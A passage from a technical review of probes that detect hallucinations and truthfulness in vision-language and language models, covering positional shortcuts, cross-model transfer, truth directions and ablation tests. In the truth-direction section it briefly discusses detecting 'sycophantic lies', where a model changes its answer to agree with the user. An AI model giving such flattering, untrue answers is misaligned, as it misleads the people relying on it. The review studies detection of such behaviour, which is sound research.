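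In the best-controlled comparison in this group, Vankadaru and DuTell turned the surprising object grey, then did the same to a region of equal size elsewhere in the picture. Changing the other region moved the model's preference by at most 0.13 logits, while changing the object had a clearly larger effect for most models. So the effect comes from the object rather than the amount of editing.

Probe researchers could build their training data in a similar way, using the same kitchen photograph with and without a fork and the same answer text for both. A probe trained on these pairs couldn't succeed by recognising a kitchen, because the kitchen would be the same in both classes. An equally large edit to the plate would serve as a control. Lietzow and colleagues suggest crossing changes to the picture with changes to the question, which would also show whether a head responds to the conflict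 or only to one side of it.

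## Shortcuts in the data and failure to transfer

Few researchers who study probes build matched pairs like the kitchen with and without a fork. Most collect one set of answers or captions, split it, and test the probe on the held-out part, which contains the same shortcuts as the rest.

An object's position in the caption is one such shortcut. Because LLaVA-1.5 tends to hallucinate late in a caption, a rule that flagged every object after the sixtieth token would do fairly well on new photographs, as long as the model and prompt stayed the same. If a user asked for one-sentence captions instead, the rule would never flag anything, and nobody could predict that failure from its held-out score.

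### How position reverses the attention gap

Many detectors assume that a VLM attends less to the image when it hallucinates. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs, using hallucination labels from CHAIR. For each object word, they measured attention to the 20 image patches that received the most, averaged over all heads in layers 5 to 18.

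Overall, the words for real objects had higher attention to the image. But when the team compared words at the same position in the caption, the hallucinated ones usually had equal or higher attention. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Some invented numbers show how it happens:

| Object | Attention if early | Attention if late | Share mentioned early | Overall average |
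|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

The averages are

correct: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

hallucinated: 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16

Attention to the image is slightly higher for hallucinated objects than for real ones in both halves of the caption. Their overall average is lower only because most of them come late, when attention to the image has fallen for every word. A detector that flagged low attention would score well on these data only because it detected late words.

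Repetition has the opposite effect. LLaVA often mentions a real object several times and a hallucinated one only once, and attention to the image is higher at first mentions than at later ones. At any given position, more of the hallucinated words are first mentions, which raises their average attention. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap between hallucinated and real objects largely disappeared. Attention averaged over many heads is therefore a poor sign of hallucination, although individual heads may still be informative.

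### HaloProbe's remedy

Position and repetition help predict errors, so HaloProbe keeps them but learns from them separately. Its two classifiers both estimate the probability that an object is correct.

The first, g, is a very small network that receives only the word's position and how often the caption has mentioned the object. It trains on the natural mix of correct and hallucinated objects. The second, f, is a two-layer network with 4,102 inputs, mostly attention statistics for each of the 1,024 heads, plus the position and repetition features and three measures of the model's confidence. It trains on rebalanced data, in which correct and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and level of repetition. Position and repetition therefore can't predict the label by themselves, so f has to learn from the other inputs.

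HaloProbe then combines the two:

P(correct) = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

This follows from Bayes' rule. Because the classes are balanced, f/(1 − f) estimates how much more likely the internal signals are for a correct object than for a hallucinated one at the same position. Multiplying it by the prior odds, g/(1 − g), gives the final odds that the object is correct. If f = 0.7 and g = 0.9, the odds are 7/3 × 9, or 21 to 1, and the probability is 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. For a late, unrepeated object with g = 0.3, the same f would give a probability of 0.5.

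On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the team replaced some of the inputs with random noise to measure what each group contributed:

| Informative inputs | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 0.501 |
| Position and repetition | 83.9% | 0.817 |
| Position, repetition and confidence | 84.4% | 0.828 |
| Attention and confidence | 88.1% | 0.921 |
| All | 90.0% | 0.935 |

Labelling every object as correct would score about 84.6%, so the accuracy of 90.0% is only a small improvement. Position and repetition alone, without any activations, give almost three quarters of the full detector's AUROC above chance. Attention and confidence give a higher AUROC, but the fourth row doesn't prove that they add information beyond position, because attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer and f could partly infer a word's position from it.

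When f was tested on position-balanced data, its AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.877, so some of its success came from position, but most did not. Surprisingly, a version of f trained on the natural data did just as well, with 0.876. Rebalancing the training data raised accuracy on this test from 72.5% to 77.6% but hardly changed how well f ranked the objects.

The most demanding test reversed the usual pattern by taking hallucinated objects only from tokens 10 to 30 and correct ones only from tokens 110 to 130. HaloProbe's accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for a detector trained in the ordinary way. The remedy helps, but accuracy is still far below 90%. Part of the drop is unavoidable if the score includes g, because g treats early objects as safe and the test is designed to make that wrong. The accuracy of f alone would show how much f still depends on position.

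### Correcting captions without editing activations

Zohrabi and colleagues used HaloProbe to correct captions in two ways. In one, GPT-5 deletes the flagged objects from a finished caption. In the other, the VLM writes five candidate continuations of 20 tokens, and the system keeps the one with the best balance of predicted correct and hallucinated objects.

With GPT-5's edits, the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing a hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% on 500 new photographs. It fell from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5. The F1 score, which also falls if a caption omits real objects, stayed the same or rose slightly. Choosing between continuations reduced LLaVA's share from 52.0% to 25.2%.

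These gains depend heavily on the shortcut. Without the position and repetition features, GPT-5's edits reduced LLaVA's share only to 37.4%, which is less than half of the original improvement. Using the shortcut is reasonable if a system always writes long captions for the same prompt, but the benefit might be much smaller for short captions. Edits guided by g alone would show how much the activations contribute to the corrected captions, but the published tests don't include them.

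The team avoided editing the model's internals because this can damage the text it generates. They compared 500 LLaVA captions with and without an intervention on attention weights. With the intervention, the share of redundant token pairs rose from 9.4% to 15.4%, and the longest repeated passage grew from 3.2 to 7.0 tokens on average. In one case, a description of a pan of food became an endless loop about rice pilaf. CHAIR would not detect this damage. The paper doesn't specify the intervention or its strength, so the experiment shows that editing can harm fluency but not how often it does.

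### Carrying a detector to another model

A detector that relies on a quirk of one model or dataset should fail on others. In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) looked for a "truthful direction" that several VLMs share. They recorded the middle-layer hidden state just before each object word, so that a detector could give a warning before the model wrote the word. They labelled an object as hallucinated if it was missing from the image's reference description, so they mislabelled real objects that the description left out.

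The detector, a small neural network, was cautious. With a threshold that flagged 1% of real objects, it caught nearly 20% of hallucinated ones. About a tenth of the objects in MiniGPT-4's captions are hallucinated, so roughly 69% of its alarms would be right:

0.1 × 0.20 / (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69

It transferred poorly when Duan and colleagues applied it directly to another VLM's hidden states on COCO photographs. They therefore added an alignment step called ComnHallu. For each model and dataset, it centres and rescales the hidden states and finds the 64 directions along which they vary most. If the columns of K_old and K_new contain these directions, a new hidden state h becomes

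h′ = h K_new K_newᵀ K_old

The method keeps the main variation in the new model's hidden states and describes it in the old coordinates. It needs those states but no hallucination labels. After this step, the detector again caught hallucinations with few false alarms.

The team then used a detector trained on MiniGPT-4 to guide other models. When the detector flags an object as hallucinated, the system goes back to the token earlier in the sentence that the model was least confident about, replaces it with the next most probable one, and generates the text again from there. It repeats this up to five times. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 19.6% to 10.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 23.6% to 11.1% for mPLUG-Owl2. Replacing uncertain words might reduce hallucinations even without a good detector, so a useful control would be to backtrack from randomly chosen objects.

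The evidence for a shared direction is also weaker than it looks because MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 both use Vicuna as their language model, so their hidden states may have had similar coordinates from the start. ComnHallu depends on this similarity because it multiplies one model's directions by the other's, which assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in both.

Shi and colleagues tested ComnHallu on less closely related models, with LLaVA-1.5 as the source. They could run it on only one of the five targets, GLM-4.6V-Flash, because the other four have hidden states of a different width. Its AUROC there was 0.516, close to chance. Duan and colleagues do report good results for Qwen2-VL, whose width also differs, although their formula requires equal widths.

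Shi and colleagues had more success with a mapping learned from examples. They also passed each target model's responses through LLaVA, paired the two models' hidden states word by word, and used ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) to predict LLaVA's states from the target's. The LLaVA probe then reached an AUROC of 0.899 on GLM and between 0.907 and 0.930 on the other target models. This suggests that the information carries over between models, but that using it requires a learned mapping.

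This transfer is still not evidence of a general truthful direction, because all the models answered the same kinds of questions and a shortcut common to their responses would also have carried over. The transferred probe also had an F1 score of only 42.1 on GLM's responses, compared with 54.1 for a probe trained on GLM's own labels.

### One truth direction or many

Researchers have studied transfer between tasks most thoroughly in text-only models. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single linear boundary could separate true from false answers on any task. They first trained a probe on attention-head outputs from LLaMA2-7B-chat, using only TruthfulQA. It classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54.4% of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

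Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on three other kinds. A logistic probe scored 69.2%, and a probe based on the difference between class averages scored 70.5%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct scored 64.8%. The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of examples, and ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800. They took these results as a sign that a universal boundary exists.

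The result might partly reflect another shortcut. Many of the datasets had no wrong answers, so the team had GPT-4-turbo write convincing false ones. A probe could then learn to recognise GPT-4-turbo's style, which would also help it on new tasks with false answers from the same model. A probe trained on the other datasets plus news summaries from the CNN/DailyMail collection scored 95.9% on further summaries from that collection, which is suspiciously high for a judgement of factual accuracy.

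Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes to predict whether models' own answers were correct, using seven datasets of trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but usually not between more distant tasks. Training on six datasets didn't solve the problem of transfer to the seventh, and neither did using a more complex probe with 16 small networks.

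They also compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but the probes for two trivia datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so calling the rest "orthogonal" is too strong. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space, the size of Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states, would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

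Cosine similarity can also be misleading because it gives equal importance to every number in the hidden state, including those that hardly vary. For example, two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −24/26, or about −0.92, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.0004, the second hardly affects either probe's score, and the two probes will nearly always agree.

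Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

In the example, this formula gives 0.99/1.01, or 0.98. Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The close match is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies those data almost perfectly, another with highly correlated scores will do well too.

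*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the mismatch. In two small language models, the directions for school science questions (ARC), a biology exam (MMLU) and TruthfulQA had cosines below 0.15 with one another. The science direction failed on TruthfulQA but still worked on related MMLU subjects, where selecting answers with it was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than selecting them by the models' own probabilities.

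Ying and colleagues found that, within a single model, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues regard as confirmation that general truth directions exist alongside specialised ones.

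A joint probe, trained on several datasets at once, can succeed even if the datasets share no truth direction. Suppose true answers raise the first number in a hidden state for geography questions and the second number for arithmetic questions. Separate probes would have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither would work on the other task. A joint probe with weights (1, 1) would work on both, but it would fail on a third task that used a third number. Azizian and colleagues' results look somewhat like this, because adding up their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

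Only tasks left out of training can distinguish a shared direction from such a sum. On those tasks, Liu and colleagues' 70% suggests that something carries over, while Azizian and colleagues' losses suggest that it isn't enough for a reliable detector. Liu and colleagues' probe classifies supplied answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues' probes classify answers that the model produced itself, so a general signal could exist for supplied answers but not for generated ones. On balance, the evidence favours partial sharing between related tasks over a single universal direction or separate ones, though some of what the tasks share may be style rather than truth.

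Even when a probe's direction partly transfers to a new task, its alarm threshold may not. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and used their default thresholds on the seventh. The probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers on average, with an 80th percentile of 69%. A method for choosing safer thresholds reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

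### Tests that would expose a shortcut

The easiest test for shortcuts is to train a detector without any activations. For captions, its inputs should include at least the noun, its position and the number of earlier mentions. HaloProbe's AUROC of 0.935 is more informative when compared with the 0.817 from position and repetition. For a mixture of benchmarks like HALP's, the inputs should include the name of the benchmark each example comes from.

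A text-only baseline should be stronger than the Naive Bayes classifier in *Mirage Probes*. If a separate language model's hidden states for the same question and caption predict the label as well as the VLM's activations do, the probe may be detecting which sentences tend to be wrong.

Matched examples remove a known shortcut. Suppose LLaVA hallucinates a bench at token 74 of one caption. A researcher can look for a caption in which LLaVA correctly mentions a bench for the first time at about the same point, and include both. In a test set of such pairs, position, repetition and the noun can't separate the classes, so a detector that uses only those features would score about 0.5. The type of scene could still predict the class, since benches are more common in parks than in kitchens. The researcher could control for that by editing the photographs.

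Changing the wording of statements can expose a different kind of shortcut. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this form from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones, as a probe would if it detected whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both forms. A similar test for VLMs could compare "There is a dog" with "There is no dog" for the same photographs.

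In a similar reversal, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the instruction, and they counted those statements as the lies. A probe that detected only truth would rank the statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and one that detected only whether a statement followed the instruction would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they don't seem to detect either property cleanly.

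Researchers can also train on one benchmark and test on another, as Zhang and colleagues did with VIB-Probe. To interpret the result, they need the score of a detector trained on the second benchmark too. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* gives both for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its own detector, CADMP, measures how attention to the image changes from layer to layer and whether hiding the most attended regions makes the answer less probable. These are the AUROCs on AMBER:

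| AMBER questions | DHCP, trained on POPE | DHCP, trained on AMBER | CADMP, trained on POPE | CADMP, trained on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.702 | 0.817 | 0.732 | 0.871 |
| Attributes | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.767 | 0.808 |
| Relations | 0.504 | 0.549 | 0.664 | 0.731 |

This version of DHCP can hardly detect relation errors, scoring only 0.549 even after training on AMBER, so its transfer score of 0.504 on relations is weak evidence of a failure to transfer. Both detectors lose the most on object questions, where AMBER's correct answer is always "no". A detector trained on AMBER may have learned to flag every "yes", which would make its higher score on these questions misleading.

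A probe that scores well on a second benchmark may still be relying on a shortcut that both benchmarks share. For example, hallucinated objects could come late in long captions in many datasets, and a probe that only detected position would then transfer well between them. The second benchmark should therefore differ from the first in the features the probe is most likely to exploit, such as caption length, answer format and the source of the photographs.

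## Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe could work on new photographs, prompts and benchmarks and still detect information that plays no part in the model's answers. Information is decodable if a trained probe can recover it from the activations, and the model uses it if changing it there changes the output.

A probe can accurately read information from a part of the hidden state that the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state is (f, f), where f is 1 if the photograph contains a fork and −1 if it doesn't. The later layers output "yes" when the first number is positive and don't use the second. A probe on the second number would be right every time, but setting that number to 0 would never change the model's answer.

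### Information that the task didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained text models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One training set contained only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task, and another of the same size mixed the tenses. They then trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. For one recurrent network, the probe reached 82.8% after past-only training and 82.9% after mixed training.

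Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the same network started from random word vectors, the probes scored only 63.1% and 63.8%. But even a network trained from scratch can keep information its task doesn't require. In an artificial task, a network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect which strings contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance.

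LLaVA's vision encoder, CLIP, is in a similar position to those word vectors. It was trained before it was attached to a language model, so its output may well contain information that the decoder never uses.

### Removing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict the property and remove its direction ŵ, a vector of length 1, from every hidden state:

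h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Then they train a new classifier on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat this until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. They then run the rest of the model on the altered states. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

They applied the method to BERT, a text model that predicts words. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right.

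| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Phrase starts were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Removing parts of speech did a lot of harm, far more than removing random directions. This control matters for interpreting the last row, because BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything. The fall to 7.1% is therefore weak evidence about grammatical relations in particular.

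These results also depend on the task. The word BERT had to predict was in its input, so the task was mostly copying. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so BERT may make slight use of phrase starts when the word is hidden.

Many researchers remove only the first probe's direction, but Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* why this isn't enough. He trained small networks to track a running state, such as how many brackets are open, and deleted the direction that a probe had found. A newly trained probe then scored within 0.02 of the first in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, the deletion still reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third. Likewise, in the fork example, deleting the first number would ruin the answers, but a new probe could still read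 the second.

A deletion that has no effect is also inconclusive, because the model may read the same information from other directions. In one pretrained model, removing a single direction lowered accuracy on a parity task by 0.02%, but removing directions until no linear probe worked destroyed almost all of the model's ability to do the task.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that iterative removal has the opposite weakness, because it also removes information other than the target. The paper recommends two more precise methods. For a yes/no property, the simpler one, mean projection, removes only the direction between the two class averages. In the fork example this direction is (1, 1), and removing it leaves (0, 0), so no probe can recover the fork. Lee and colleagues did the same when they removed δ, and their probe fell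 to chance. All these methods remove only what a linear probe can read, and a model may also use information in other forms.

A model sometimes uses part of what a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth direction changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The researchers also split the activations into 16,384 features. Removing 16 that aligned with the direction and strongly affected the output changed the model's behaviour on 12.1% of statements, while removing random features changed it on 0.7%. By contrast, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that pushing activations along a hallucination probe's direction corrected none of the model's errors.

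### The VLM Reliability Probe

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can predict with what the model uses in three VLMs (LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B). They call their set of measurements the VLM Reliability Probe.

They began with the common idea that an answer is more trustworthy if the model's attention is sharply focused. For each layer, they averaged attention over all heads and all answer tokens, and rescaled the weights on the image patches to sum to 1. They then computed the entropy

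H = −Σ m ln m

where m is one patch's share. The entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one patch, 2.3 if it is spread evenly over ten, and 6.4 if it is spread evenly over LLaVA's 576. They also counted how many separate clusters the most attended patches formed.

Neither entropy nor the number of clusters predicted correctness. Over 3,090 questions, their correlations with it were −0.012 and 0.001. PaliGemma once focused tightly on a dog and wrongly answered that it wasn't wearing a collar. Attention was scattered in about 22% of LLaVA's correct answers, mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

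Hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, which suggests that the models need those patches. But Mann and colleagues don't report the effect of hiding a random 30%, so some of the loss may come from having less of the image.

Hidden states predicted correctness much better. These are the AUROCs on POPE's adversarial questions, scored on the models' own answers:

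| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sharpness | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The paper includes no baseline that receives only the model's answer. Such a baseline could do better than chance if most errors were of one kind, for example false "yes" answers. How much better can be worked out. Let t be the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes", and n the share of absent objects for which it answers "no". With equal numbers of present and absent objects, the share of "yes" is (1 − n)/(2 − t − n) among wrong answers and t/(t + n) among right ones. A classifier that flags every "yes" then has

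AUROC = ½ + ½ [(1 − n)/(2 − t − n) − t/(t + n)]

Flagging every "yes" as an error gives the highest AUROC when the model makes few errors, all of them on absent objects. This rule then flags all the errors and about half of the correct answers, so its AUROC approaches 0.75. Flagging every "no" has the same limit. The answer alone therefore can't explain AUROCs of 0.956 or 0.971, but it could in principle explain PaliGemma's 0.738.

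Other shortcuts remain possible because Mann and colleagues split the questions at random within each class and don't mention keeping training photographs out of the test set. The test set is also small, with 200 of the 1,000 questions. Qwen2-VL answers 87.4% of POPE questions correctly, so it would get only about 25 of these wrong. It is also puzzling that the paper recommends layer 31 for LLaVA, which is the last layer if the count starts at zero, when it reports an AUROC of only 0.620 for a linear probe on the last layer.

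For PaliGemma, output confidence was a better detector than the probe on two other benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.892 against 0.795 on VQAv2 (general questions about photographs) and 0.859 against 0.806 on TextVQA (questions about text in photographs).

Mann and colleagues also tracked how the right answer emerges by converting the hidden state at each layer into token scores and measuring the correct token's lead over its strongest competitor. In LLaVA, right and wrong answers began to diverge around layer 21 of 32, and most of the lead's growth came from feed-forward units rather than attention heads. The lead had an AUROC of 0.72 for LLaVA, but it can't serve as a detector because computing it requires the correct answer.

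### What the ablations show

Mann and colleagues tested whether LLaVA uses the information a probe reads. They trained a sparse probe, which gives most units a weight of zero, on the 4,096 units of layer 31, then disabled the five units that most influenced the probe. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, while disabling five random units did not change accuracy. They conclude that LLaVA's reliability depends on a small, fragile circuit.

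The drop is four answers. Even if those were the only answers that changed, all four would be losses by chance one time in sixteen, assuming gains and losses were equally likely. On questions about identifying objects, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.7%, a loss of one question in twelve. That is at most four answers out of 48, unless other kinds of question improved.

The random units may also be too easy a comparison. The value of one of the five influential units differed by 27 between right and wrong answers, while the next three differed by about 3. Disabling a unit with large values disturbs the model more, whatever information the unit contains, so the control units should have values of similar size. The paper's results for single units are also inconsistent. The text lists changes of at most half a point, while a figure caption lists an average drop of 30.1%.

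In the other two models, removing units had little effect. PaliGemma fell from 97% to 96% when the researchers disabled 1,000 random units, about half of the layer. Qwen2-VL rose from 55% to 57% when they disabled 2,000 of its 3,584 units, and to 60% when they skipped the layer's feed-forward unit. They infer that these models spread the information so widely that they can lose half of it.

The test could hardly have detected a drop in Qwen2-VL's accuracy. If the questions were mostly yes/no, guessing would score about 50%, only about five points below the model's score. With 100 questions, the standard error of its accuracy is also about five points. PaliGemma's accuracy had plenty of room to fall, so its result is more informative. It shows that the model's answers survive heavy random damage to one late layer, but not whether they depend on the information that predicts errors. Testing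 that would require removing the information and checking that a refitted probe can no longer predict errors.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure of whether a model uses an internal signal of its own errors, because the model could answer equally well without one. If the model used the signal to express doubt or revise its answers, removing the signal would change how often it did so, and accuracy might not reflect that change. The signal could also be a by-product of the error. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the attention changes in Role-Break cause hallucination or result from it.

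### Why sharpness fails where separate heads succeed

The null result for attention does not necessarily contradict DHCP and Role-Break, which predict errors well from attention weights, because the measurements differ in three ways.

First, averaging over heads can hide errors that individual heads would reveal. Suppose that on wrong answers one head's attention to a patch falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The average stays at 0.3, although either head alone would reveal the error. Averaging over heads also reduced Role-Break's accuracy.

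Entropy also describes only how attention is spread within the image. A head that spreads 40% of its attention evenly over ten patches has an entropy of 2.3, and so does a head that spreads 4% evenly over them. Role-Break uses the total share of attention that goes to the image, which entropy discards.

The labels also differ. Mann and colleagues predict errors in the model's own answers, while Role-Break's highest POPE scores come from forced answers, which a probe can often classify by detecting that they conflict with the model's own answer. This difference in labels can't be the whole explanation, since DHCP also worked on LLaVA's own answers, at least on COCO photographs.

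Mann and colleagues' own results fit this account. When they gave a neural network the averaged attention maps from all 32 layers, including where in the image the attention went, its AUROC rose to 0.725. That network had 18,432 inputs and about 600 training questions, whereas DHCP's designers wrote more than 300,000. The sharpness of a heat map is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, but the attention weights behind it contain more information than the heat map shows.

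### Visual information that doesn't reach the answer

VLMs sometimes make errors even though their activations contain enough visual information to avoid them. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports an early example. Linear classifiers on the projected image features were at least 99.58% accurate on two simple shape tasks, while the VLMs often failed to state the correct answer.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with their own vision encoders. One task shows two photographs of the same scene, with a dot in the first and four labelled dots in the second, and asks which dot marks the same point. Comparing the patch vectors at the dots from one encoder, DINOv2, gave the right answer in 81.9% of cases. The VLM built on DINOv2 scored 17.0% with the photographs and 25.1% with a blank image. On a second task, choosing the nearer of two objects, the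 encoder scored 88.7% and the VLM scored 65.3%, or 59.7% with a blank image.

The information was still present in the projector and the language model's layers, where similar readouts worked, though some became worse at the last layer. Fine-tuning the language model also helped more on most tasks than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude that the language model fails to use the information it receives.

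However, the readouts and the VLM don't do the same task. The encoder's readout receives the positions of the dots, while the VLM has to find the dots, read their labels and compare the points. After fine-tuning, the language model attended more to the dots and labels, so it may have failed to find the right patches before. The depth readout also uses a separate network trained to estimate depth. These results show that a suitable method can extract the information, but the VLM may never have learned that method.

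Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*) studied value vectors, the content that attention heads copy from image patches. They averaged these vectors over each image and chose the option most similar to the reference image. On questions about which of two pictures has the same art style as a third, this method was right and the model was wrong in 33.3% of cases, while the reverse happened in 6.0%. The figures were 18.5% and 6.7% for visual similarity, and 7.5% and 2.5% for matching points on objects.

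Predictions from the value vectors were correct on 81.1% of the art-style questions, while the model answered 53.8% correctly. Guessing would score 50%. With 234 questions, selecting a head that scored well by chance couldn't explain a gap this large. But here too, the researchers supplied the comparison between images, and the model may never compute it.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures attention on questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. Deeper layers attended more to the marked part than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. The researchers then darkened the parts of the image that received little attention from selected layers and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight VLMs.

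LLaVA-NeXT-7B had the largest gain, 11.1 points, but this is little evidence about whether LLaVA had information it wasn't using, because the team used attention from Qwen2.5-VL to darken the pictures for the LLaVA and InternVL models, for technical reasons. The four Qwen and Gemma models gained 5.5 points on average, which is better evidence. Even so, a model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread the number on it. Darkening the rest of the picture may help the encoder read the number in the first place, rather than help the model use something it had already read.

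### When the recovered knowledge isn't visual

Repeating a probe experiment with a blank image can show whether knowledge that a model seems to have but not use really comes from the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view. They trained probes to recover the right answer from the model's hidden states, then repeated the questions with a plain grey image. There were two possible directions, so guessing would score 50%.

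| Relation | Probe accuracy | Model's answers, real image | Model's answers, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85% | 82% | 49% |
| Above or below | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| In front or behind | 77% | 31% | 45% |

Amplifying the relevant direction in the middle row raised accuracy from 59% to 79% without any training, but the same change raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey image, so nearly all of the gain was independent of the picture. The model strongly tended to answer "above", although "below" was right in 69% of cases, and weakening such a tendency can improve accuracy without any visual information. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model has visual knowledge it fails to express, even though the middle row looks like a clear case of this.

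Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's 94% to the same tendency. That doesn't quite follow, because a fixed preference for "above" would be the same for every question and couldn't help a probe identify the right answer. The object names could help, since lamps are usually above tables. With the grey image, the model's accuracy averaged over the two classes was 70%, so the wording contains some information about the answer. The rest of the probe's accuracy could come from the picture, in which case the model would have visual information that it doesn't use. Training the same probe on hidden states from the grey image would test this directly.

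On depth questions, the model uses the picture, but doing so makes its answers less accurate. It scored 31% with the real image, which is below chance, and moved closer to chance when a grey image replaced it. A photograph from another question had much the same effect, so the grey image's blankness wasn't responsible.

### What a convincing causal test needs

The kitchen photographs with and without a fork would make a good test for a hallucination probe. A researcher could ask the model whether each photograph contains a fork, then copy the activations that the probe depends on from the run with the fork into the run without it. If the model uses those activations, its answer should move from "no" towards "yes". Copying avoids the unnatural states that can result from setting activations to zero.

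The researcher should repeat the procedure with many random sets of heads or directions from the same layers, keeping the number the same and the changes similar in size. If the experiment deletes information instead of copying it, the researcher should also refit the probe afterwards to confirm that the information is gone.

The effect should also be specific, so copying the fork's activations shouldn't change the answer about the plate. An intervention that makes the model more likely to answer "no" to every question would stop it from reporting some forks that aren't there, but would also make it miss plates that are. If an improvement is supposed to come from visual information, it should disappear when the image is replaced with a grey one.

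The test needs enough questions and a baseline accuracy well above chance. Suppose an intervention turns 4% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The net loss is two points, and with 200 questions its standard error is 1.7 points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 600 questions.

For captions, the researcher also has to check the rest of the text. If an edit removes a fork that isn't in the image, the caption should still mention the plate and the knife that are, and it should be as fluent as before.

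## From probe accuracy to what a model believes

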